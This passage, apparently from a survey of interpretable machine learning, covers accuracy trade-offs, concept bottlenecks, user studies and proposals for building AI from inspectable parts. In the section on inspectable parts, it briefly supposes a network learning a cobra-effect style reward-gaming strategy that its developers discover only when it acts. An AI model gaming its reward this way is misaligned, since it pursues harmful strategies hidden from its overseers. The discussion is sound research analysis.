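Elo rates methods by wins and losses, as in chess, and ignores the size of each win. The 240-point gap between LightGBM and EBM means LightGBM should be more accurate on about 80 per cent of the datasets. The margins are fairly small when measured by improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. If the best method had an error of 10.0, the average improvability scores would correspond to errors of about 10.7 for RealMLP, 10.9 for LightGBM and 11.7 for EBM.

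EBM therefore loses often, but not by much. If LightGBM were wrong on 20 per cent of cases, a similar ratio of errors would put EBM at about 21.4 per cent. Whether EBM belongs to the Rashomon set then depends on *θ*, and somebody has to judge whether 1.4 points matter for the decision at hand. The figures may also overstate how accurate a readable model can be, because the EBM entry combines many separately trained EBMs. A single EBM would be easier to read and probably a little less accurate.

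The averages hide large differences between datasets. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared additive models with and without pairs of features on six datasets, including ones on bike rentals and diabetes. BAM, Koike's own model, adds up 15 components. Each depends on at most two features and has a single peak or valley, so a person can view it as a simple contour map.

| Model | Bike rentals: error (lower is better) | Diabetes: AUC (higher is better) |
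|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single features only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 components | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

For diabetes, the simplest model is almost as good as the most complex one in the table, as Rudin would expect. For bike rentals, letting the EBM use pairs of features halves its error. The effect of the hour probably depends on the day, since many people cycle to work at eight on a Tuesday but not on a Sunday, and a sum of separate curves cannot express this. BAM achieves about two thirds of the improvement that pairs give the EBM, and its components are much easier to read. Koike did not tune the rival methods, so small differences in the table mean little.

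Additive models fared better in older comparisons. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that they remain competitive with neural networks on tables. But the networks have since improved. The newest kind trains once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing answers without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model of this kind reached an Elo of 1676 on TabArena but ranked only 11th of 99 entries. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) places its own model fourth of 109 entries on a November 2026 leaderboard, with an Elo of 1904, 94 points below LimiX-2-1016. Elo depends on which methods take part and how the organisers score them, so these scores can't be compared directly with EBM's 1292.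 They do show that a comparison with boosted trees no longer measures all the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model.

### Images and text

Rudin's position on images has become more cautious. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, stated that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult image benchmarks. In her 2025 essay, she calls image recognition a problem without noise, because a photo that contains a chair always contains a chair. She adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and that very complex networks dominate in images and language.

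In these areas, the claim that the Rashomon set is large and includes a readable model is mostly an assumption. Networks trained from different random starts often reach similar accuracy, so many good settings of the weights exist, but all of them may compute features that nobody can read. Semenova and her co-authors warn in their 2019 paper that many settings can also produce exactly the same answers, which makes the set look larger without adding variety.

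The measured losses vary widely:

- **Concept bottlenecks:** joint training came within 2.4 points of an ordinary network on the bird photos, and Mechanistic CBM lost 3 to 7 points with about five concepts per decision.
- **Prototypes:** COMiX lost 4.6 points on ImageNet, while ComFe ranged from 1.9 points above a simple classifier on the same network to 1.3 points below it.
- **Separate detectors:** the small flower recogniser was 16 points behind an ordinary network.
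- **Programs that call vision models:** ViperGPT was 24 points behind the best trained model on questions about images, although nobody had trained it for that task.
- **Language models:** Steerling-8B scored about 10 per cent below its peers in relative terms, and OpenAI's sparse transformers needed an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more computation to match ordinary models.

The smallest losses in accuracy come from designs in which one large opaque network still computes all the features. These results are good evidence that the last step can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but much weaker evidence about how much is lost by making the detectors separate or the whole computation readable. The best evidence on separate detectors is still the small flower experiment.

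### What makes a comparison fair

Many published gaps are hard to interpret because the two models differ in more than their readability.

Models compared on accuracy should have equal leakage. A bottleneck whose scores carry hidden information about the bird's species can match an ordinary network, but partly because it works like one. Researchers should therefore report a leakage score beside each accuracy figure, because a bottleneck that seems to lose no accuracy may just leak a lot.

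Inspectable models should also be compared at **equal sparsity**, meaning that a person has to read roughly the same number of parts to follow a decision from each. On the bird photos, Mechanistic CBM's lead over the label-free model was almost 16 points at the strictest limit on the number of parts, but only 3 points on average when looser limits were included. Either number alone would be misleading, so it is better to plot accuracy against the number of parts, as Koike does for BAM.

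**Unequal compute** can bias a comparison for or against inspectable models. Steerling-8B was compared with models that used more computation, so its concepts may reduce accuracy less than the results suggest. The game-playing programs in *Code to Control* look better because they were compared with a briefly trained network. Readable models can also take a long time to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to use few parts took significantly longer to train. A fair comparison should also count the work of labelling concepts, whether people or language models do it.

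A fair comparison needs strong baselines for both readable models and neural networks. Rudin objected in 2018 to comparing CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a modern neural network and concluding that readable models are inaccurate. Newer methods search for the best small tree instead of choosing one branch at a time, as CART does. The opposite mistake is to compare a carefully tuned readable model with an untuned network. Trying only one readable method is also risky, because the 16 classification methods had no stable ranking in the study of 216 tables. Analysts should try several, choose between them on held-out data, and use separate test data for the final comparison.

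Rudin would add that a fixed dataset is an unfair test, because people can use a readable model to find mistakes in the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. Her 2018 paper reports that the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same version of the data. She told Scallan that when the power engineers could read the models, they helped correct both the models and the data, and accuracy then rose well above what the opaque models had achieved. This is a benefit of readability, but an opaque model trained on the corrected data might have improved too. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to retrain both kinds of model after every correction.

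Such comparisons take work, and a company that sells an opaque model has little reason to make them. Rudin proposed that organisations introducing opaque models for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They could still tune the interpretable model carelessly, but they would risk public criticism if someone else built a better one.

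## How many parts can be learned, labelled and read

Most of these accuracy comparisons involve one task and a fixed list of concepts. A system with a broader scope needs a longer list, which makes three problems worse: the list may lack a concept that the task requires, the labels that train the detectors may be expensive or wrong, and people may be unable to read a decision that depends on so many parts.

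### Concepts that are missing or have no name

Leaving a concept off the list lowers the highest accuracy a bottleneck can reach without leakage, as with the crows and ravens. It can also distort the reasons, because an explanation can use only the concepts available. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed this with a post-hoc method that explains a network's answers as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. They applied it to the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of labelled photos. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. The second collection also made "dog" one of the main concepts for a cornfield. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of its photos, compared with 0.5 per cent in the first.

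Names for single neurons were just as unstable. Of 123 neurons labelled with both collections, 60 received very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

A listed concept can also be harder to learn than the answer. In one experiment, the concepts that explained "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding a bathtub. A bottleneck has to detect the concepts first, so its answer would depend on detectors less reliable than a direct classifier.

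A sparse autoencoder can find useful patterns that have no common name, but a bottleneck built from its entries will lack any pattern the autoencoder misses.

### What labels cost

The number of labels grows with the number of concepts multiplied by the number of examples. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photos, so labelling every photo for 1,000 concepts would take 1.2 billion yes-or-no judgements. A person who made one judgement per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 167 years.

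Detectors can learn from far fewer examples. Bogani and colleagues trained detectors for six email concepts on 6,384 labels (about 1,100 per concept) and for six bird concepts on 28,470 (about 4,700 per concept). Even at 1,000 labels per concept, a list of 1,000 concepts would need a million labels, which a model can produce far more easily than people can. GPT-4.1 labelled Mechanistic CBM's ImageNet concepts for a few hundred dollars, and Atlas labelled a language model's whole training collection. Cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2020, and the accuracy of the labels matters more.

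Positive labels are less reliable on long lists of concepts, because most of the added concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 photos, and a labeller, human or machine, gets 95 per cent of judgements right. The labeller correctly marks 95 of the 100 photos that show the concept, but also wrongly marks 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 marked photos, or 16 per cent, show the concept.

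### How wrong labels reach the decision

If these mistakes are random, a detector can still learn the concept from enough examples. The labeller marks 95 per cent of the photos that show the concept and 5 per cent of those that don't. A detector that learned these rates perfectly would give the two groups scores of about 0.95 and 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage, because the detector learns the pattern. Suppose the labeller tends to overlook petals on closed flowers, and the detector therefore gives the tulip a petal score of 0.6 instead of 0.9. In the plain weighted sum, petals have a weight of 2, so the total falls by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, and the answer becomes "not a flower". The same fault affects every other class that uses the petal score. Testing on more photos from the same labeller would not reveal the fault, because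 the test labels contain the same mistakes.

A combiner trained on the detector's scores can partly compensate for their errors, for example by giving petals less weight. The answers may then improve even though the petal score is still wrong. If someone corrects that score by hand, the combiner will still apply the weight it learned from the uncorrected scores.

### How many concepts people will read

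Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of why a network classified a photo as a bedroom. The explanation is a sum of 37 terms, one per concept, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. Each term is readable, but few people would work through all of them.

The researchers tested how the length of an explanation affects readers with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. With 8 concepts to look for, participants recognised 72 per cent of those in each image. With 32, they recognised 57 per cent. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts. Even the short explanations helped little, since people who saw 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who saw example images instead. Results varied widely between participants. The limit of 32 reflects how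 many concepts people were willing to look through, and the number they can use well is probably smaller.

### AnyBottle: keeping only the concepts a task needs

One response is to start with a large pool of concepts and keep only those that a particular task requires. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, do this with the help of a "teacher", an opaque classifier that already performs the task. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same underlying network. AnyBottle then repeats four steps:

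1. It fits a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and records the part that the sum fails to explain.
2. It takes the examples with the largest unexplained part and finds the areas of each image that influence the teacher but not the current concepts.
3. It makes a shortlist of unused concepts that are active in those areas.
4. It adds the concept on the shortlist that best matches the unexplained part.

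The score in the last step is

score = size of (**c** · **R**) / size of **c**

where **c** lists a concept's activation in every example and **R** lists the unexplained parts. Suppose the teacher's score for "chainsaw" has unexplained parts of 0, 0, 2 and 2 in four photos. A concept with activations of 0, 0, 1 and 1 scores 4/√2, or about 2.8. A concept with an activation of 1 in all four photos scores 4/2 = 2, so AnyBottle picks the first. In a real run on ten kinds of object, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

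After choosing the concepts, AnyBottle trains the final combiner on randomly shortened versions of the concept list. The combiner can then answer from the first few concepts and stop once its confidence is high enough. Two active concepts were enough to pass 90 per cent confidence for a photo of a gorilla, and three were enough for a boxer dog. Reaching 95 per cent for a polar bear took 14.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle kept 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teachers. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a weighted sum of all the autoencoder's active entries. The exception was a set of skin lesions, where it needed 135 concepts to reach even 90 per cent of its own final accuracy. The results for text show how much of a large pool can be unnecessary for a narrow task:

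| Task | Sum of all active entries | AnyBottle |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of news articles | 31,477 concepts, 90.4% correct | 94 concepts, 90.4% correct |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 25,893 concepts, 73.6% correct | 100 concepts, 76.0% correct |

These are good results, but five of the six image datasets had 20 classes or fewer. A system that recognises thousands of things would need concepts for all of them, so the full list of concepts could become long again.

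AnyBottle also depends on its teacher. With a weak teacher, it classified only 44 per cent of the medical sentences correctly, although a sum of all the active entries reached 71 per cent. An accurate teacher can cause a less visible problem. Stammer and colleagues warn that AnyBottle selects concepts because they reduce disagreement with the teacher, whether or not they are good reasons for the classification. If the teacher recognises flowers partly by the lawn around them, AnyBottle will tend to select "lawn", and the bottleneck will repeat the teacher's mistakes.

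They expect people to notice such shortcuts more easily in a short list, and recommend that a person check the names against what is known about the subject. A short list also makes it practical to name the concepts more carefully, for example by having an AI agent edit images to find out whether a concept responds to colour or shape. The plan is sensible, but they did not test whether people find the shortcuts.

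### Sorting concepts into levels

Another response is to keep a long list of concepts but organise it. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-CBM, which uses two lists. General concepts, such as "has four legs", predict a category like "dog", and more specific ones predict a class like "Tibetan mastiff". GPT-4 proposed the general concepts and sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories. CLIP's comparisons of images with text replaced hand labels.

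The two levels learn together. Training encourages them to use the same area of the image and penalises combinations that don't fit, such as "golden retriever" with "cat". The table compares models that use the same kind of underlying network. The first three models have few non-zero weights in the last layer, but they can use more than the five concepts per decision that De Santis and colleagues allowed.

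| Model | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, few weights in the last layer | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| HIL-CBM, specific classes | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary network, no limit on weights | 76.1% | 76.7% |

Having more concepts does not fully explain HIL-CBM's advantage over the label-free model. When Xie and colleagues gave the label-free model the same number of concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet rose only to 72.1 per cent.

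The model predicts the category and the specific class separately, although the explanation reads as if it first recognised a dog and then worked out the breed. The specific classifier receives only the specific concepts. On ImageNet, the two classifiers disagreed about the category of 16 per cent of photos. The specific class belonged to the right category 88 per cent of the time, while the general classifier was right only 82 per cent of the time. The general concepts therefore explain the category prediction but not the choice of breed.

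The levels become connected when a person corrects the category. The model can then rule out every class outside it, which leaves an average of 16 of the 1,000 classes. This makes a wrong answer easier to fix, even for someone who cannot identify the breed.

Fifty people rated the models' explanations for 35 images from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.4 for helping people understand the classification, compared with 2.8 for the label-free model. Each model's average rating for accuracy was almost identical to its rating for understanding. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict or correct the model's answers.

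### When seeing the model makes errors harder to catch

People can rate an explanation highly without using it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured what people did with a readable model in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of features. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights. For each flat in the test, the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

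In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at 12 flats. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow good predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct the bad predictions for the two unusual flats.

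The later experiments suggest that the extra information distracted participants. People who saw the weights corrected errors better when they first had to estimate the price without the model. When the researchers added a note that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. An interface may therefore help more by flagging an unusual case than by listing every contribution. The participants were members of the public using a simple pricing model, so the result may not apply to experts who use the same system every day.

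### Changing concepts to test an answer

Bogani and colleagues limited their bottlenecks to six concepts to avoid this kind of overload. They randomly assigned the 363 people who judged emails and the 342 who judged sparrows to the different kinds of help, and did not tell them whether their answers were right.

The concepts added little to overall accuracy, but in the sparrow study people were right on 88 per cent of the items where they changed at least one concept and on 79 per cent of the others. In the email study, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. Participants changed 22 per cent of the wrong email concepts, but also 9 per cent of the correct ones. People chose which items to work on, so the difference for sparrows may partly reflect which photos were easy to check.

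Using the concepts may also lower people's opinion of a model. In both studies, participants who changed concepts were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. That could be a healthy reaction to seeing its mistakes, but Bogani and colleagues warn that people might also ignore good answers. The researchers tested only choices between two classes, and tasks with more classes usually need more concepts.

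### Concepts in a self-driving car

The most realistic test of concepts with users comes from MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) modified a planner, the part of the car's software that chooses its path. For each scene, the planner scores 146 possible paths by how closely they resemble human driving and selects the highest-scoring one. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces the planner's last layer with a concept detector and a new scoring network that receives only the detector's output. One version used 8 concepts and 500,000 labelled scenes, and another used 10 concepts and 3 million scenes. In simulations, the modified planner performed within 1 per cent of the original on every measure of driving.

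The researchers installed CW-Net in a car on a private track and showed its concept values to the safety driver. Three surprises followed:

- **Parked cars:** the car kept stopping before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display gave a high value for "close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car away from the parked cars, and it started driving again.
- **A traffic cone:** the car repeatedly braked beside a cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place.
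- **A cyclist:** the car always stopped safely, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. The driver had already become more cautious after noticing the low value.

The parked-cars case used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept detector ran beside the original scoring layer and did not affect the path. The case is evidence that a post-hoc explanation can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the bottleneck was useful.

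In an online study, 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of these events. Each answered questions about the cause before and after seeing the concepts. Understanding improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others. The study had no comparison group, so some may have improved just from watching the recording again.

A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas to compare 51 people who saw the concepts with 48 who saw only speed and steering. In surprising situations, those who saw the concepts were better at identifying what the car had detected (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted (1.00) and what it would do if the situation changed (0.61). In ordinary situations, their understanding of why the car acted was 0.51 standard deviations lower, though this difference was not significant after correction for the number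 of tests. For safety reasons, a person drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers chose moments when the human driving resembled the planner's behaviour. The study therefore did not test predictions about a car that the planner was controlling.

The concept detectors were weak. On average, they found 77 per cent of the cases where a concept was present, but only 23 per cent of the concepts they reported were there. Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly detected concept can reveal what the planner fails to represent, as it did with the cyclist. But it is surprising that 8 or 10 poorly detected concepts could preserve nearly all of the planner's driving ability. The scoring network is itself a neural network that the driver cannot read, and it receives raw concept scores, which easily leak information beyond the concepts' names. Replacing the scores with the true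 labels and comparing the chosen paths would show how much the planner depends on this extra information.

### One decision and the whole system

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator, an engineer and a manager may need different things from a readable model. The safety driver needed one or two concepts quickly, and a way to test them by moving the car. An engineer investigating false braking needs to know how often it happens. Knowing that the car tended to slow down across 50 occasions when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 0.5 is more useful for that purpose. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny suggests passing such data to engineers to help them improve the system.

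A system can have many parts to inspect even if it explains each decision briefly. Mechanistic CBM can classify an ImageNet photo with about five main concepts, but its 2,648 concepts and 1,000 classes allow for more than 2.6 million weights. An auditor has to consider even the concepts that rarely matter, because one of them may cause a serious error in a small group of cases. Checking the names alone, at five minutes each, would take about 12 hours for the 145 concepts that AnyBottle kept on average and about 2,800 hours for the 33,732 named concepts of Steerling-8B.

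Software can do some of this work by listing every photo for which removing "lawn" would change the answer, and an auditor can then look only at those. The list is reliable only if the concept called "lawn" detects lawns, so the auditor also needs the detector's error rates on photos with independent labels. In all the user studies described here, people judged individual cases or explanations, so the studies provide no direct evidence about how well people can audit a complete system.

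Repairs also differ between the two tasks. A user who corrects a concept's value changes one answer, while an engineer who changes a weight affects every later decision. Xie and colleagues describe a photo of a bell tower that HIL-CBM classified as a church because it had detected a bell. They corrected the answer by lowering the weight of "a bell" for "church" and raising it for "bell tower". Many churches also have bells, so an engineer would have to test the new weights on photos of churches before keeping them.

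## Arguments for and against building advanced AI from inspectable parts

Most inspectable systems so far handle one kind of task. Steerling-8B can write about anything, but its transformer is still opaque. Some researchers want to build far more capable AI from inspectable parts, including systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Their proposals differ in what to store outside a neural network and how to recombine it.

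### Knowledge stored as graphs

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes keeping common sense and frequently used skills in the network and moving detailed knowledge into an external store. Some large language models can recite the first 824 digits of pi, and he finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion weights is the best way to store the 824th digit. The external store would hold "quasilinguistic neural representations", which he introduced in a 2021 technical report, *QNRs*, as an upgrade of human language.

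Each entry is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Nodes take the place of words, and links take the place of grammar. Each node holds an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar things get similar lists. In an entry for "a daisy beside a wall", the daisy's node could use a hundred numbers to record the flower's exact colour and stage of growth. To answer a question, a system would find entries with similar embeddings, compare and combine them, and write useful results back to the store. Drexler (2021) argues in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that machines need to read and also to write things worth keeping.

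If many systems shared the store, correcting one entry would correct it for all of them. Reading an entry would be harder, since a list of a hundred numbers means nothing to a person. Drexler expects that people could usually translate entries roughly into ordinary language. In the worst case he considers plausible, they could tell only an entry's topic, such as stars or molecules. Many language-model systems now routinely use the simpler half of his idea when they search a store of ordinary text by comparing embeddings. The shared store of graphs is still a proposal.

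Kralisch's design, *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, is for an agent that acts in a simulated world. It keeps general concepts, such as "tree", in a large graph called the Prop-room, and the current scene in a smaller graph called the Stage. The agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. It matches what it senses to concepts in the Prop-room and adds a new concept if nothing fits.
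2. It copies the matching concepts to the Stage, in as much detail as its current goal requires, and fills in particulars such as the shape of this tree's branches.
3. It uses the values it is sure of to narrow down the others. One of the uncertain values is its own next action.

If the goal is to find food and a fruit is visible in the scene, the most consistent action is to walk to it. The goal has its own node, so a researcher could look at the Stage and see what the agent is trying to do. A neural network would probably still handle perception. Kralisch presented the design as a research idea without a prototype and does not strongly expect it to work.

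A related 2023 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, proposed a method for developing such designs. Researchers would start with a system small enough to understand, predict what it would learn from given data, and test the prediction. They would enlarge the system in small steps and return to theory whenever a prediction failed.

### Knowledge stored as code

The AI safety company Conjecture proposed "Cognitive Emulation" in 2023. It wanted to join simple components into systems that imitate the logical steps of human thought without simulating the brain. A chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons that a person does. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and mark every place where they needed it, much as Rust programmers mark code as "unsafe" when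 the usual protections against memory errors do not apply.

Conjecture aimed to build a system whose abilities have predictable limits. As a test, an organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without behaving much differently. Conjecture withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI, but this left outsiders with little to evaluate. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

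Segerie and Gédéon built their flower recogniser to test part of a larger plan, in which language models would write an AI system as ordinary code. Each new ability or correction would be a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers examine before it is added to the program. Small networks would do only what code could not. The plan would produce many specialised systems instead of one general one. A household robot, for example, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. The flower recogniser was the only working example they presented.

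*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes using compression to extract a complete model of the world as readable code, with no agent attached. If a thousand notes about different birds each repeat the same 60 characters about feathers and eggs, the repeated text takes 60,000 characters. Defining "bird" once and then writing the four-letter word a thousand times takes 4,060. A powerful enough compressor would therefore have to discover concepts that many observations share. DreamCoder builds its library on a similar principle, but Ruthenis wants to apply it to a large and varied collection of natural data.

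To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure the program's length in a language people know, such as Python. Including an opaque network would then make the program much longer, because it would have to list every weight. If the best description of the world needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest program would have to define them step by step from familiar ones, as a physics textbook does.

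Ruthenis takes human thought as evidence that such a model can exist, because people understand complicated things by dividing them into parts. But people can recognise petals without being able to write down how, so some human knowledge may have no short readable form. In September 2025, Ruthenis said the theory for learning abstractions was well developed. The account of how to recognise a familiar thing in a new form was only preliminary, and there was almost nothing on how to sort raw data into suitable sets. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

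By late 2026, none of these proposals had produced a rival to the leading AI models, which were still large networks that developers train as a whole.

### The case for building with inspectable parts

An engineer who can read a system's parts can look for dangerous behaviour before anyone uses the system. Segerie and Gédéon allude to the story of a reward for dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes. If a network learned a similar strategy, its developers might find out only when it acted on it. In a program, a reviewer could find the function that carries out the strategy, and the record of changes would show when it appeared and what problem it was meant to solve. The reviewer could then remove that change and rerun the tests.

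Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, adds an argument aimed at researchers who hope to understand ordinary networks after training:

1. Suppose researchers can understand a highly capable network completely without making it much less capable.
2. Its behaviour must then follow from principles simple enough for people to recognise.
3. Engineers could use those principles to design a system directly.
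4. Designing a system is probably easier than extracting the principles from a network that training has arranged without regard for readability.

In his analogy, someone who wants safe transport has a broken car and a healthy elephant, and repairing the car is easier than studying the elephant until it is as predictable as a car.

One reply is that engineers do not yet know the principles needed to build advanced AI from inspectable parts, and they study trained networks to learn them. Another is that people may be able to recognise a clever mechanism they could not have invented. Training might find thousands of subtle parts, each of which makes sense once somebody has isolated it.

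In a follow-up, *Mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, Krueger argues that the main obstacle to both building AI from inspectable parts and reverse-engineering a trained network is that people have to understand an explanation of a very complex system. He sees no reason why this should be easier when the explanation comes from a trained network. This is a fair point about complete understanding, but many uses of interpretability need much less. A tool that detects when a model is lying could be valuable even if nobody knew how the model chooses between "is" and "was".

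The bird experiments by Koh and colleagues give step 4 some support, because training attributes into a network was easier than recovering them afterwards with probes. But people already had names for those attributes. Experience with sparse autoencoders has been mixed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind gave the method a lower priority in March 2025, a month before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on understanding networks. Such setbacks make building readable systems more attractive, but they are not evidence that anybody can build a capable one.

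### Whether code is easier to read than a network

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that much of the apparent readability of logic and code comes from labels. He uses a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet. The diagram seems obvious with these labels, but replacing them with random strings makes the model hard to understand without changing its answers.

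The flower rule has the same weakness. A program that checks whether *x*17 and *x*42 are both above 0.5 computes exactly what "petals and disk" does. The names help only if *x*17 really detects petals, which the name doesn't prove. A label can also mislead people badly, as in the sheep model, which counted "nose extended-V", a sign of severe tension, as evidence of comfort. Wentworth sees an advantage in unlabelled networks because, without labels, people are not tempted to think they understand the network.

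Critics of this view point to modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Any programmer can read the usual code for this, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 12. Researchers found that a small network trained on a similar task had learned a different method, which treats numbers as angles. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five o'clock is 150, which add up to 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network did this on several circles at once, using sines and cosines.

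Even with every quantity named, the network's method is harder to follow than adding and taking a remainder. It would still be harder to follow if a programmer wrote it in Python with sines and cosines. Readability depends on the method as well as the language, so a project that translates networks into code would also have to find simpler methods.

Modular arithmetic is also an unusually easy case, because an ordinary program for it contains no learned numbers. A more realistic comparison might be between an image network with 100 million weights and a program with 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names. The program would be somewhat easier to study, but still hard to understand.

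Other replies on Wentworth's page mention large programs that people do understand, such as the Unity game engine and the software Pixar uses to render films. No single person knows every line, but programmers can find the part that handles shadows and change it. People named those parts as they wrote them. A learned model could have billions of parts that people or other models would have to name afterwards, and some may be more like a physicist's hunch than a familiar concept such as a shadow. Guide Labs' experience with Atlas suggests that language models can now name groups of words about as well as people can, but checking that each part matches its name is still harder.

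Wentworth accepts that systems with more structure can be easier to interpret, but thinks the central problem, connecting what is inside a system to things in the world, is the same however much structure the system has. Separate parts make that connection easier to test, because an engineer can run one part, such as a petal detector, alone on labelled photos.

### Whether powerful predictors must be complex

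A mathematical result seems to rule out simple and powerful AI altogether. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, *K*(*ω*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The complexity of a predictor, *K*(*p*), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that

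if *p* can learn every sequence with *K*(*ω*) ≤ *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the predictor or on *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be very complex itself, even if it has unlimited time and data.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence using a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong.

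| Predictor's rule | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 … |
| Guess the last digit again, starting with 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … |
| Guess the digit from two places back, starting with 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 … |

The program that produces the defeating sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, the defeating sequence must be more complex than *n*, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*.

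The theorem applies to neural networks as much as to readable code, so it is no reason to prefer networks. It also requires success on every sequence up to the limit, including those designed to defeat the predictor, whereas a useful AI only has to predict the world it works in. Finally, the theorem concerns what the program contains before it receives any data, and Legg points out that a very simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition can learn a repeating block a million digits long by copying it from the data.

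The proof also sets a minimum length but does not restrict how the contents are organised. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to remember, but readers can find and understand one article at a time. Ruthenis needs a world model with this kind of structure, which the theorem does not exclude.

The theorem does not guarantee such a structure either. To prove that powerful predictors exist, Legg describes one that runs all programs up to length *n* in parallel and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. The procedure is short and easy to understand, but it requires knowing how many of those programs produce endless sequences. That number takes about *n* bits to write down, and no general method can calculate it. Nearly all the predictor's complexity would therefore lie in a number that nobody could check.

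Legg also shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity, because some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. This is a greater problem for plans that depend on proving an AI safe than for Segerie and Gédéon's plan, which requires only code that people can read and test.

### Whether general methods will win anyway

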